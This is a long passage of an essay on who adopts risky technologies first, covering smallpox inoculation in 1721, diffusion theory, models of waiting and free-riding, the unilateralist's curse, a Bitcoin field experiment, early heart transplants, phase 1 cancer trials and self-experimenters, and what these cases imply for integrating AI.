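# Who adopts risky frontier technologies first, and what that implies for AI integration

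## What it means to adopt a risky technology first

A first adopter is a person or organisation that takes up a technology while its risks are still largely unknown. Some first adopters are enthusiasts who accept the danger themselves for the sake of a benefit. Others choose it on behalf of a child, a servant or a prisoner, and a technology can also harm people who had no part in the choice. Smallpox inoculation, which doctors in Boston and London began to try in 1721, is an early and well-documented case in which all three happened within a few months.

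Inoculation meant giving someone smallpox on purpose. Guerrini's *Smallpox in the archives* describes the Turkish method: the operator pricked the pustules of a patient with a mild case, collected the matter on a needle and put it into scratches on a healthy person's arm. If all went well, that person fell mildly ill, recovered and never caught smallpox again. People in Turkey, China and parts of Africa had long practised some form of this. Edward Jenner's safer cowpox vaccine came only in 1796.

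### Boston and London in 1721

The Boston minister Cotton Mather learned of inoculation from Onesimus, an African man he held in slavery, who showed him the scar on his arm. When smallpox returned to Boston in 1721 after nearly two decades, Mather urged the town's doctors to try the method. Only Zabdiel Boylston agreed, according to Historic Bostons' *ANTI-VAXXERs and the smallpox debate of 1721*. On 26 June he inoculated his youngest son Thomas, an enslaved man named Jack, and Jack's small son. Boylston had already survived smallpox, so he could not usefully test the method on himself. Jack barely reacted, and Boylston concluded that Jack must already have had the disease.

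Boylston later counted 6 deaths among 282 inoculated people (2.1%), against 844 deaths among 5,759 people who caught smallpox naturally (14.7%). He published the figures in London in 1726, and the James Lind Library's *Zabdiel Boylston's evaluation of inoculation against smallpox* reprints them. On these numbers, natural smallpox was about seven times as deadly. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of inoculation, because someone who declined it might never have caught the disease. Boston had roughly 10,600 inhabitants, so a little over half of them fell ill and 8% died. Many of the others had presumably gained immunity in an earlier epidemic. For a person without that immunity, the chance of dying after declining inoculation was probably between 8% and 15%. Inoculation still looks much safer, but nobody in Boston could have known that in June 1721.

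Lady Mary Wortley Montagu, the wife of a former ambassador to Constantinople, was the first to act in England. She had already had her son inoculated in Turkey, and in April 1721 she told the surgeon Charles Maitland to inoculate her daughter. Maitland recalls in *Mr. Maitland's Account of Inoculating the Small Pox* that he pleaded for a delay and asked for two physicians as witnesses. One of the physicians who came to see the girl had lost other children to smallpox, and in May he had Maitland inoculate his only remaining son.

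The Princess of Wales wanted more proof before she risked her own children. On 9 August, at royal command, Maitland inoculated three women and three men in Newgate prison, aged between 19 and 36. In return they were to receive a complete pardon, according to the James Lind Library's *Thomas Nettleton and the dawn of quantitative assessments*. *Unaccountable Subjects* (Weinreich, 2019) uses archival records to show that the six already held pardons on condition of transportation to the Americas, so they stood to escape exile. Historians had long believed that they would otherwise have hanged.

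Five of the prisoners developed mild smallpox. The sixth, Richard Evans, did not react, and admitted only afterwards that he had had smallpox in prison the previous September. With a pardon at stake, he had good reason to keep quiet. Maitland then used another of the prisoners, nineteen-year-old Elizabeth Harrison, to test whether inoculation gave protection. She nursed a servant with smallpox, and then Maitland "obliged" her (his own word) to sleep every night in the same bed as an infected boy of ten. She stayed well. Weiss and Esparza (2015), in *The prevention and eradication of smallpox*, report that charity children from the parish of St James were inoculated next, followed by the royal children. Once the royal children had recovered, inoculation became widely acceptable among the aristocracy and gentry.

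The people in this story went first on different terms. The physician with one surviving son was close to a need-driven adopter, someone who goes first because their situation is bad and no accepted remedy is open to them, although the boy bore the risk. Jack, his son and the parish orphans were conscripted subjects, meaning that an authority they could not practically refuse used the technology on them. The Newgate prisoners are harder to classify. Weinreich argues that the doctors had to allow them some autonomy and struggled to manage their participation, but the prisoners could not bargain freely with the Crown while it held them in prison. No one in the episode was a self-experimenter, someone who chooses to test a technology on themselves, with some knowledge of it, in order to learn. Boylston could not be one because he was already immune.

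Adopting a technology can also harm or endanger bystanders, who are neither its users nor its targets. On 2 October 1721 Maitland inoculated Mary Batt, the two-year-old daughter of a Quaker family near Hertford. She had about twenty pustules and recovered. Six of the family's servants, who had hugged and carried her while she was ill, caught natural smallpox, and one maid died. Maitland wrote that he had never suspected that the child was infectious. He blamed the maid's death on her refusal to be governed during her illness, and he ended the same pamphlet by calling inoculation, if prudently managed, "always safe and useful".

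James Jurin, the secretary of the Royal Society, later compared the death rates of inoculated and natural smallpox in England. The maid caught smallpox from an inoculated child, so her death, if anyone reported it, would have counted as a death from natural smallpox and made inoculation look safer by comparison.

The people who gained most were yet another group. The royal children and the gentry received a procedure that others had already tried. Boylston became a Fellow of the Royal Society. Weiss and Esparza note that inoculation became so lucrative that English inoculators later opposed Jenner's vaccine to protect their trade. Onesimus supplied the idea, and Boston's educated men argued in print over whether the word of an enslaved African could count as evidence.

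### Adoption, use and exposure

Adoption is the decision to take up a technology, use is putting it to work, and exposure is being within reach of its effects, whether or not one chose to be. In the Batt household, Mary's parents adopted inoculation, Maitland used it, and Mary and the six servants were exposed to its effects. One person can fill all of these roles, as a self-experimenter does, but much of the trouble with early adoption starts when different people fill them.

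Known risk also differs from uncertainty. Someone who bets on a roulette wheel faces a known risk because they can list the possible outcomes and give the odds of each. Under uncertainty, people don't know the odds, and sometimes they don't know all the possible outcomes either. It had not occurred to Maitland, for example, that Mary Batt could infect the household. Early risk is the chance of harm to anyone in the period before good safety evidence exists, and people who take an early risk usually cannot say how large it is.

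The first trials did little to reduce the uncertainty. If inoculation had been as deadly as natural smallpox, which killed about one patient in eight in England, all five of the susceptible Newgate prisoners would still have survived about half the time (7/8 to the fifth power is 0.51). In 1722 Thomas Nettleton, a Yorkshire physician, suggested to Jurin that comparing death rates would settle the argument. He reported 636 deaths among 3,405 natural cases and none among the sixty people he had inoculated. Sixty survivors in a row would be very unlikely at a death rate of one in eight, but would occur about 30% of the time at a rate of one in fifty. Nettleton therefore had good grounds for thinking inoculation safer than natural smallpox, but much weaker grounds for thinking that it carried little risk.

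Jurin took up the suggestion and advertised for cases. He recorded only whether each patient lived or died, which avoided arguments about how severe a case had been. By 1726 he had counted 13 deaths among 624 inoculated people and 2,848 among 22,151 cases of natural smallpox, or roughly one in fifty against one in eight. From then on, parents could use numerical estimates to weigh the risk. Guerrini points out that still no one understood how inoculation worked or why it sometimes failed badly.

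Opponents objected that inoculators turned away pregnant women and people in poor health, and so compared a healthy group with smallpox patients in general. This is an early complaint about a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the people who adopt first differ from those who adopt later. The James Lind Library suggests that the full title of Boylston's book, which says he inoculated "all sorts of persons", may have been a reply to this complaint.

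### Rogers's categories and the S-curve

The usual vocabulary for early and late adoption comes from *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), by the American sociologist Everett Rogers. Rogers assumed that the dates when members of a population adopt something new form a bell curve around the average date. He divided the curve into five groups by standard deviation, a measure of spread.

| Category | When they adopt | Share of adopters |
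|---|---|---|
| Innovators | more than two standard deviations before the average | 2.5% |
| Early adopters | between two and one before | 13.5% |
| Early majority | up to one before | 34% |
| Late majority | up to one after | 34% |
| Laggards | more than one after | 16% |

The percentages are rounded areas under the bell curve, so the 2.5% figure for innovators comes from where Rogers put the cutoff rather than from an empirical finding.

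The total number of adopters over time follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then faster, and then levelling off. Rogers attributes this pattern to communication, with people adopting after they hear from or watch someone who already has. In the simplest model, if F is the share of the population that has adopted, the rate of new adoption is proportional to F(1 − F). The rate is low at the start, when there are few adopters to learn from, and low again at the end, when there are few people left to persuade. It peaks when half the population has adopted.

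Researchers have spent decades looking for traits that predict who adopts an innovation first, with patchy results. *Innovators and early adopters in the diffusion of innovations* (Dedehayir, Ortt and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 59 studies published since 1995. Of the 24 that examined age, half found that younger people adopted sooner, while the others found that older or middle-aged people did, or found no effect. The results for income were somewhat more consistent, with richer people adopting sooner in seven of eleven studies. Earlier work had shown that the traits vary with the product, so the first buyers of new fashions do not resemble the first buyers of new computers. It had also found that people who consider an innovation early and reject it are much like those who accept it. Other people do not always follow the first users. Rogers gives the example of a village well installed by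 aid workers, where the first user is likely to be an outcast and may put the neighbours off using it.

Inoculation fits the S-curve poorly in its early years. *Patterns of smallpox mortality in London, England, over three centuries* (Krylova and Earn, 2020) reports that 857 people were inoculated in Great Britain from 1721 to 1727, and only 37 in 1728. Wide uptake came much later and on better terms. *Fire with Fire*, a history of eighteenth-century inoculation, records that the parish of Wotton-under-Edge in Gloucestershire paid a surgeon to inoculate its poor in 1756, and that two of his 336 patients died. That death rate, 0.6%, was under a third of the Boston rate. One town proves little, but it illustrates how much safer the same technology can be for later adopters.

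The larger limitation is that Rogers's categories sort people only by when they adopt, not by who is harmed, who was forced or who profits. Boylston is plainly an innovator under this scheme. Jack decided nothing, so he is either left out or, absurdly, counted as an innovator too. The Batts' maid has no place in the scheme. Modern research has the same gap. Of the 16 medical studies that Dedehayir and colleagues list, they class 12 as business-to-business, which means that the adopter is a professional or someone else acting within an organisation. In a study of how robot-assisted surgery spreads, the surgeon is the adopter, so the adoption curve leaves out the patient.

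How soon someone adopts a technology compared with other people is also a poor guide to the early risk they take. A first adopter uses a technology before there is good evidence that it is safe. If a technology spreads widely before its harms appear, most of the population can be first adopters in this sense, including people Rogers would place in the late majority.

### AI integration and three questions

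AI integration is the entry of AI systems into work, care, public administration, bodies and decision-making. It covers an office that drafts its letters with a chatbot, a benefits agency that uses a model to rank claims, and an implant that relies on one to interpret nerve signals. It also covers AI agents, which can take actions such as running programs or sending messages as well as answer questions. The people who adopt an AI system, use it and are exposed to it can easily be different. For example, an employer buys a screening system, a recruiter runs it, and the applicants are affected by the result. The date of adoption can also be unclear, because a supplier may replace the model behind a product overnight and make a longtime customer a first adopter again without the customer's decision.

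Early adoption raises three questions, for AI as for inoculation. What can the first users' experience show about how safe a technology will be for everyone else? When is a person's consent to an early risk valid, if nobody can yet tell them how large the risk is? How do early adopters come to influence the rules and habits that later users inherit?

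## Why anyone goes first when waiting is safer

Waiting is usually safer because people who hold off on a new technology can see what happens to those who don't. Boylston's neighbours had to guess at the risks of inoculation in 1721, but by 1726 a parent in London could check Jurin's death rates before deciding. Some people still go first because they have little to lose or cannot wait. Others overestimate their chances or simply like being first.

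### The odds a person needs

Suppose a technology will either work or fail, and someone must decide today whether to adopt it. Let S be how well off they will be if it works, F how well off they will be if it fails, and U how well off they will be if they stay put. If p is the chance that it works, adopting is worth pS + (1 − p)F on average. This is more than U when

p > (U − F)/(S − F).

The top of the fraction is what the person loses if the technology fails, and the bottom is the gap between the best and worst results. The units measure how much each result matters to the person, so any dislike of gambling is already in the numbers. Here are three people for whom success is worth 100:

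| Person | U | F | Loss if it fails | Gain if it works | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 10 | 0 | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| In the middle | 60 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Well buffered | 80 | 70 | 10 | 20 | 33% |

A buffer is money, insurance, skill or status that limits how badly off a person is if the technology fails. In this example, the desperate person and the well-buffered person each stand to lose only 10 points, the first because they are already near the bottom and the second because their buffer limits the loss. If the technology has a 40% chance of working, both adopt it and the person in the middle declines.

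The result is sensitive to F. Someone at 80 with no buffer, who could fall to 0, would need an 80% chance of success. The desperate person's threshold is low only because failure would hardly make things worse. If failure meant starvation, with F at −100, that person would need a 55% chance.

F also covers only what the person deciding cares about and can foresee. Mary Batt's parents, for example, would have left out the danger to their maid.

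### Farmers, founders and chief executives

One can explain any decision after the fact by choosing suitable values of U and F, so a fair test needs an independent measure of what people have to lose. Wealth is the obvious candidate, and *Stratification and Risk-Taking* (Cancian, 1967) used it to study farmers. Earlier research had generally found that richer farmers adopt new methods sooner. Cancian thought this odd, since a rich farmer has more to lose from a gamble and less to gain.

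He proposed that wealth makes farmers less willing to take risks but better able to pay for new methods and learn about them. He expected two exceptions to the first effect. The richest farmers might take extra risks to keep their lead, and the poorest might be unusually cautious because one failure could ruin them. If so, upper-middle farmers should be more conservative than their wealth would suggest.

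Cancian developed the idea in Zinacantan, a Maya community in southern Mexico, where a government agency had opened centres that bought corn above the usual market price. Selling there meant dealing with a bureaucracy, and most of the farmers could not read or speak Spanish. He divided 93 farmers into four groups by how much corn they planted. In the first stage, 20% of the poorest group sold to the centres, as did 26% of the lower-middle, 19% of the upper-middle and 56% of the richest. In the next stage, 47% of the remaining upper-middle farmers started selling there, but none of the remaining poorest farmers did. The upper-middle farmers seem to have been waiting to see how the others got on.

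He then compiled seven studies from Mexico, Japan and the United States. In all seven, upper-middle farmers adopted less in the first stage than the average of the groups just above and below them. If each study were equally likely to go either way, the chance of this happening in all seven would be 1 in 128. But the same data count against the idea that the poorest and richest farmers both go first. The poorest group adopted least in five of the seven studies, while the richest adopted most in six and came a close second in the other.

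Even the claim that people of upper-middle status are conservative has not been well supported. Gartrell and Gartrell (1985), in *Social status and agricultural innovation*, looked for Cancian's curve in 34 studies and found little support for it. A straight line fitted much better, with adoption rising steadily with status, although the slope varied considerably. The encyclopedia article *Agricultural Innovation* treats the question as settled in favour of the straight line.

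A poor farmer has a low U but can still lose a lot by going from poverty to hunger, and may be unable to afford a tractor, however good the odds. To go first, someone who is badly off must also have little left to lose and be able to get the technology. A patient dying of an untreatable disease fits that description much better than a poor farmer.

Sociologists have made a related argument about status. As Cancian describes it, George Homans thought that people of high status can safely break with convention, while people of low status get so little reward for conforming that they lose little by stopping, which leaves the middle as the most conventional group. In 2001 Damon Phillips and Ezra Zuckerman developed this into a theory of middle-status conformity, with evidence from Silicon Valley law firms and investment analysts. Homans already had to make an exception for the people closest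 to outright rejection by their group. Like the poorest farmers, they still had something to lose, and in one experiment they guarded what they said in public.

Studies of business leaders are mixed. The University of Arkansas' *CEOs from Highest Social Class Take the Most Risks, New Study Finds* describes a survey of 265 chief executives, in which those from lower- and upper-class families took greater strategic risks than those from middle-class families. The lower-class result doesn't show that desperate people go first, because a chief executive who grew up poor is no longer poor, and people from poor families whose gambles failed did not become chief executives. Neff, Hayman and colleagues (2025), in *Founders' Social Class Origin, Risk-Taking, and Venture Performance*, found that risk-taking helps explain why founders from higher social classes do better. Overall, there is fairly good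 evidence that buffered people go first and weaker evidence that desperate people do, at least when they still have a livelihood to lose.

### What waiting is worth

The threshold formula treats adoption as a choice between now and never. In practice people can often wait, which changes the calculation a lot.

Suppose other people are already trying the technology, and in a year everyone will know whether it works. Someone who waits can then adopt it only if it works. Waiting avoids the loss U − F if the technology fails, which is an average gain of (1 − p)(U − F). But if the technology works, they miss a year of benefits. If the benefits are spread evenly over ten years, this is an average loss of p(S − U)/10. Going first is better only when this average loss is larger than the average gain.

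On these assumptions, the desperate person needs a 53% chance of success instead of 10%. The well-buffered person needs 83% instead of 33%, and the person in the middle needs 94% instead of 60%. If the chance is 70%, only the desperate person goes ahead. The well-buffered person would lose 1.6 points on average by not waiting, and the person in the middle would lose 15.2. The desperate person is the least willing to wait because success would improve their life so much. If they were going to die within the year, waiting would be worth nothing to them, and their threshold would drop back to 10%.

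Free riding means waiting while others take the risk, then using what they learned. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2020) works out how large the advantage can be in the multi-armed bandit, a standard model of trial and error. In each round, a player chooses one of several slot machines whose average payouts are unknown. The player's regret is how much less they win, on average, than if they had played the best machine every time.

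When a player learns alone, regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds even under the best strategies. A machine's poor payouts may just be bad luck, and a player who never tries it again could be stuck with an inferior machine forever. The player therefore has to keep retesting the machines that look worse, though less and less often. Regret never stops growing, but the growth is slow. Between round 1,000 and round 1,000,000, the natural logarithm only doubles, from 6.9 to 13.8.

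An observer who can watch this player does much better, with regret that stays below a fixed ceiling however long the game lasts. The observer can achieve this without seeing the payouts, by always choosing the machine the explorer has played most often. But the explorer has to be reliably sensible. Jung and colleagues construct an explorer who occasionally plays the worst-looking machine for a long stretch. This explorer's average regret still grows only logarithmically, but anyone who copies their most frequent choice falls further and further behind.

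All of this assumes that a machine is as good for the observer as it is for the explorer. Jung and colleagues also study a version in which people differ, so the best option for one may be bad for another. They can still guarantee that the observer's losses are bounded if two conditions hold. The observer must resemble the explorers, in the sense that a list of the observer's relevant traits is a weighted sum of the explorers' lists, and every explorer must have tried every option often enough.

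For example, suppose a drug's effect changes in a straight line with age, and the two explorers are 30 and 40. A 35-year-old can average their results, but a 60-year-old has to extrapolate by tripling the older explorer's result and subtracting twice the younger's. This magnifies noise in the results, so all else equal, the theorem requires 26 times as many trials from each explorer for the 60-year-old as for the 35-year-old. If pregnancy affects the outcome but no explorer is pregnant, no weighted sum of explorers will match a pregnant observer. Some inoculators turned pregnant women away, so their records were of little use to pregnant women.

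The observer also has to know what the explorers are like and how they fared. An explorer might try a treatment, get bad results and drop it. Those same results would mean the treatment is bad for an observer who resembles the explorer, but good for one who is the explorer's opposite in the trait that matters. Jung and colleagues prove that an observer who cannot tell which case applies may suffer the same logarithmic losses as someone learning alone. First adopters are often unusual people, so their results can mislead later users in this way.

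Sometimes an institution decides who will explore. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (Baek and Farias, 2021) considers two groups that share access to an uncertain treatment and each have their own alternative. Suppose that the shared treatment helps 40% of patients, while group A's alternative helps 50% and group B's helps 80%. Testing the shared treatment on a hundred patients then means 10 fewer recoveries if they come from A and 40 fewer if they come from B. Testing only on A minimises total losses, and B learns from the results without losing any recoveries.

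Baek and Farias prove that policies that minimise total losses behave this way quite generally, and they consider this unfair. Their proposed method for sharing the burden, tested on dosing data for the blood thinner warfarin, balances the benefits across groups while raising total losses only slightly. But an institution that considers only total losses will tend to experiment on the people with the worst alternatives, whether or not they would have volunteered.

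If everyone can see everyone else's results, each person would rather others did the exploring. The economists Bolton and Harris analysed this problem in 1999, and *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (Keller and Rady, 2020) summarises and extends their work. In the model, each player divides their time between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky one of unknown quality. Players free-ride because other people's experiments can replace their own.

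Bolton and Harris also found an encouragement effect, which works in the opposite direction. If my experiment goes well today, other people will experiment more tomorrow and I will learn from their results, so I am more willing to start. An inoculator who sent his cases to Jurin, for example, could hope to learn from everyone else's. Keller and Rady find that this effect disappears when players value the future as much as the present. In that case, how much each player experiments depends on how much they would expect to gain over the safe option if they knew which option was better, compared with how much they expect to lose by trying the risky one now.

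### Why first adopters tend to be optimists

So far we have assumed that everyone knows p, the chance of success. Early in a technology's life, people have to estimate it, and their estimates differ. Suppose that 1,000 people are in the middle person's position, with no option to wait, and need a 60% chance of success to adopt. The true chance is 40%, and their estimates follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so the group is unbiased on average. About 23 of them will put the chance above 60% and adopt, and the average estimate among those 23 is about 64%. They need not be reckless by temperament, since they adopt because they happened to overestimate the chance of success by a wide margin.

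Economists know a version of this problem as the winner's curse. The highest bidder in an auction has often overestimated what the item is worth, and pays too much. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how the same mechanism can harm other people. Several actors all want what is best for everyone, and any of them can take a step alone that will affect everyone. If each relies on their own judgement, the step goes ahead as long as the most optimistic of them thinks it is a good idea, even if the others disagree.

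If N actors independently judge whether a harmful step is safe, and each has a chance q of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − q)^N. With ten actors and a 10% chance of error, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that someone acts is about 65%.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

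Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this situation be less willing to act alone. They could pool their information, take a vote or require stronger evidence before acting. In one version of their model, a lone actor should go ahead whenever the estimated value of the step is above zero. That threshold rises to 0.54 standard deviations with two actors and to 1 with four. A majority vote does nearly as well as knowing the true value.

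The 65% figure depends heavily on assuming that the actors' mistakes are independent. In a note to an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) accept that real actors are likely to have overlapping information. Ten doctors who have read the same misleading report tend to make the same mistake. If the ten always agree, the chance that anyone acts is 10%. If their errors follow bell curves with a correlation of one half, the chance is about 40%.

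Correlation changes how the mistakes cluster, but the average number of actors who get it wrong is still one out of ten. When the ten always agree, there is a 90% chance that nobody acts and a 10% chance that everybody does. If one actor is enough to cause all the harm, as with the rabbits, shared errors make disaster less likely. If the harm grows in proportion to the number of adopters, the average harm stays the same and the worst case becomes more likely.

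Other departures from the model make the problem worse. Shared optimism raises q, and if q were 20%, the chance that at least one of ten independent actors goes ahead would be 89%. People who think a step is a bad idea may also never acquire the means to take it, so those who can act would already be more optimistic than most.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often contain the damage. A researcher who finds a promising drug molecule should usually pass it on despite signs of side effects, because later testing exists to catch them. Entrepreneurs are often wrong about their prospects, but society benefits when they try. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most when there is a small chance of enormous harm, when regulation is weak (he cites leaded petrol in the 1920s), and when a technology is too new to have rules.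 He gives future AI as an example that combines all three.

The forum essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes a different objection to Bostrom and colleagues' principle, using their own concession that many celebrated advances came from people who ignored their contemporaries. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought he shouldn't.

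Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that past societies may have been so deferential that some excess optimism was useful. Both replies are plausible, but it is hard to weigh them without a count of the unilateral acts that went badly. Their mathematical point doesn't depend on either reply. When anyone can act alone, those who do will be more optimistic than the group they came from.

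### Being first as a motive

Some people value being first for its own sake. The best evidence comes from a 2014 experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where the student Bitcoin club raised enough money from alumni to offer each of the 4,494 undergraduates $100 in Bitcoin, which most of them had never used. In *Seeding the S-Curve?*, Catalini and Tucker (2016) studied what happened when some of the keenest students had to wait for theirs.

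Students had five days to join a waiting list and set up a digital wallet, and 3,108 did so. Catalini and Tucker classed the first quarter to sign up, 777 students, as natural early adopters. These students were also more likely to be top programmers and to have built their own mobile apps. About half of all the participants, chosen at random, then received their Bitcoin two weeks after everyone else, with no explanation. Catalini and Tucker recorded who exchanged it for dollars within two weeks of getting it:

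| Students | Cashed out, received on time | Cashed out, received two weeks late |
|---|---|---|
| Natural early adopters | 10.8% | 18.3% |
| Everyone else | 9.8% | 9.6% |

The delay made no difference to most students, but it nearly doubled the rate at which early adopters gave up, which amounts to roughly 30 extra students. A gap that large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand.

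Catalini and Tucker tested several mundane explanations. Early adopters might have needed the cash, but the effect was just as strong among students with a credit card or a paid internship. It also held among students who were new to Bitcoin and so had no other wallet to move the money to. Early adopters sold at no better prices than other students, which suggests they hadn't used the two weeks to study the market.

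Catalini and Tucker favour an explanation based on identity, in which some early adopters wanted to be ahead of their peers and lost interest when they weren't. If that is right, the effect should be strongest where other people would notice. In smaller dorms, the delay raised the odds of cashing out about 4.3 times as much for early adopters as for other students, compared with 1.7 times in larger dorms and 1.2 off campus. The pattern fits, but the small-dorm figure comes from only 532 students and is consistent with anything from about 1.3 to 15, so the difference between small and large dorms could be chance. The comparison between dorms where few students already used Bitcoin (4.5) and dorms where more did (1.3) is somewhat more convincing. Annoyance at the delay may still explain part of the result.

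When early adopters gave up Bitcoin, other students seem to have followed. By chance, some dorms had a larger share of their early adopters in the delayed group, and other students in those dorms also gave up Bitcoin faster. MIT News' *Bitcoin study* reports that after 225 days these dorms had 45% fewer active users than the rest. This estimate is less certain than the main result because it compares a limited number of dorms instead of thousands of students.

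The experiment is better evidence about motives than about early risk. The Bitcoin was a gift, so nobody could end up poorer than they started, unlike investors who later lost their own money in cryptocurrencies. MIT students living together may also care more than most people about being technically ahead. Still, some of them gave up something valuable, since the original $100 in Bitcoin was worth more than $700 by July 2017, according to MIT News.

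Even a small reward for being first can change who adopts. In the earlier example, with a 70% chance of success and a clear answer due in a year, the well-buffered person would lose 1.6 points on average by not waiting. If being first is worth 2 points to them, they go ahead. The person in the middle would lose 15.2 points, so they would still wait if offered the same 2 points.

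## People who go first because their alternatives are bad

Need-driven adopters usually have some time, independence or comfort left to lose, and how much they have left makes a large difference to the odds they should accept. If they had nothing to lose, as is often said of desperate people, F would equal U in the threshold formula, meaning that someone whose treatment failed would be no worse off than if they had never tried it. The threshold would then be zero, so even a one-in-a-million chance of success would be worth taking.

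Suppose an operation gives a patient five years of life if it works and kills them on the table if it fails. A newspaper might describe patients with two weeks, six months and two years left to live as dying, but they should accept different odds. Counting only length of life, the patient with two weeks left should accept any chance of success above about 0.8%, while the one with six months needs 10% and the one with two years needs 40%.

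### The first heart transplants

In January 1964 the Mississippi surgeon James Hardy transplanted a chimpanzee's heart into a dying man. According to *History of Heart Transplantation*, the patient was in shock, with a failing heart, an amputated leg and a breathing tube in his neck. Being that ill left him almost nothing to lose, but it also made the operation unlikely to work. The new heart could not keep up his circulation, and he died an hour later.

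Christiaan Barnard carried out the first human-to-human heart transplant in Cape Town on 3 December 1967. His patient, Louis Washkansky, was a 53-year-old diabetic with severe heart disease. His legs were so swollen that doctors had drained them with needles, and the punctures had become infected. The new heart worked well for almost two weeks. Then shadows appeared on X-rays of his lungs, and the team could not tell whether the cause was rejection or infection. They guessed rejection and increased the drugs that suppressed his immune system (Brink and Hassoulas, 2009, *The first human heart transplant and further advances in cardiac transplantation*). He actually had pneumonia, which the drugs made worse, and he died on the eighteenth day.

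Barnard's second patient, the dentist Philip Blaiberg, lived for 593 days and went home from hospital. Surgeons elsewhere were already following. Brink and Hassoulas give the worldwide results:

| Year of operation | Transplants | Alive after one month | Alive after one year | Alive after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 102 | 53% | 19% | 10% |
| 1969 | 48 | 58% | 15% | 13% |
| 1970 | 16 | 63% | 25% | 19% |

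Nearly half of the 1968 heart transplant patients died within a month. It is hard to say how much life they lost, because there was no control group of comparable patients who did not get a transplant. A patient with a week to live had little to lose, but the operation was a poor bet for anyone who could have lived another year with their own heart, since fewer than one in five recipients lived that long.

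Enthusiasm collapsed almost as fast as it had grown. The American Medical Association recommended a moratorium in 1970, and the number of centres doing the operation fell to ten, according to Masarone, Gravino and colleagues (2025), in *Heart Transplant*. Barnard argued that stopping would itself be unethical. Only his hospital and three others (Stanford, the Medical College of Virginia and La Pitié in Paris) ran major programmes continuously through the 1970s.

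Sixty-four teams in 24 countries performed the 166 operations in the table. That is fewer than three patients per team, too few for a surgeon to learn much about rejection. Stanford had done 20 transplants by 1970 and reported that 35% of its patients were alive after a year, about twice the worldwide rate. Four of the first ten patients in Cape Town lived for more than 18 months. These centres may have chosen healthier patients, so experience may not explain the whole gap. Still, many people probably took the risk with teams that were badly placed to help them or learn from them.

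Two later advances made the operation viable. In the early 1970s the surgeon Philip Caves introduced an instrument for taking small samples of heart tissue without opening the chest. This let doctors look for rejection directly, which Washkansky's doctors could not do. Then came cyclosporine, a drug that prevented rejection with fewer side effects than the older drugs. American regulators approved it in 1983. Masarone and colleagues report that one-year survival then rose from below 50% to over 80%, and surgeons now perform more than 5,000 heart transplants a year.

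Barnard also found a way to make failure less deadly. In 1973 one of his patients died in the operating theatre because the donor heart did not work. When he broke the news, someone asked why he could not have put the old heart back. Surgeons had been discarding diseased hearts that were still of some use to the patient. His team then developed an operation that left the patient's own heart in place and added the donor heart as a second pump. If the new heart failed, the old one might keep the patient alive, which raises F in the threshold formula. Three of the first five patients lived for more than ten years.

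### First-stage cancer trials

A phase 1 trial is usually the first test of a drug in people, and its main purpose is to find a tolerable dose. In cancer research, the participants typically have advanced disease and have had at least one standard treatment fail. *Therapeutic outcome of early-phase clinical trials in multiple myeloma* puts the response rate in the 1970s and 1980s at under 5%, where a response means that the cancer shrank by a set amount. At that rate, more than 95% of participants faced the side effects without any measurable benefit.

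The odds have since improved. Chihara, Flowers and Nastoupil (2022) analysed trials of almost 14,000 patients in total, sponsored by the US National Cancer Institute. The share of patients whose tumours shrank rose from 9.6% in 2000–2005 to 18.0% in 2013–2019, while the share who died from the treatment stayed at about 0.7%. According to an interview published by the National Cancer Institute, older and sicker patients had a slightly higher risk of dying from the treatment.

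Response rates differed widely between cancers. They improved markedly for melanoma and for bladder, breast and kidney cancer, but stayed low for pancreatic and colon cancer. The 18% average is therefore too high an estimate for a patient with pancreatic cancer.

A response does not necessarily mean a longer life, because some tumours shrink and then grow back. A trial without a control group also cannot show how long the patients would have lived otherwise. In phase 1, the chance of receiving a drug that is later approved for general use is much lower than 18%. MDedge's *How Many Patients in Early Cancer Trials Get Drugs Ultimately Approved* cites earlier research that put it at 1 in 83. In phase 2, where researchers test the chosen dose on more people, the chance is 1 in 6, or about 1 in 11 counting only treatments with a substantial benefit.

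Among children with cancer, the patients with the fewest alternatives also seem to be the least likely to respond to experimental treatment. *Contemporary Characteristics and Outcomes of Pediatric Oncology Patients* covers 242 courses of phase 1 treatment and reports a response rate of 27.6% in a child's first trial and 9.4% in later ones. A child who enters a second or third trial has presumably run out of better options. After each failed treatment, a family has reason to accept a lower chance of success, but the next treatment also tends to be less likely to work.

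Participants can lose much of their remaining time even when the treatment is very unlikely to kill them. The children's treatment lasted a median of six weeks. For someone with three months to live, six weeks of hospital visits and side effects could take up about half of the time left. Whether the treatment is worth that time depends on what else they would do with it, which response rates and death rates don't measure.

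### Treating themselves outside the medical system

Many people who adopt out of need are not dying. Van Nostrand's *We're All One Crisis Away From Taking Unlicensed Research Peptides* describes a few dozen interviews with people she calls health hackers, who experiment on themselves because ordinary medicine has not solved their problem. They include a diabetic who helped build her own automatic insulin system, transgender women adjusting their hormones, and people buying weight-loss drugs on the grey market. Van Nostrand, a health hacker herself, asked her doctor for tirzepatide, an approved weight-loss drug, after years of poor health. The doctor agreed, but her insurer refused to pay the price of $1,500 a month, so she bought retatrutide, which was still experimental, from unofficial sellers.

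Her interviewees accepted that experiments are risky but thought doing nothing was riskier. They were not thrill-seekers, and one man who called himself unusually tolerant of risk said he would never ride a motorcycle. They also said they would not have started experimenting if the medical system had met their needs.

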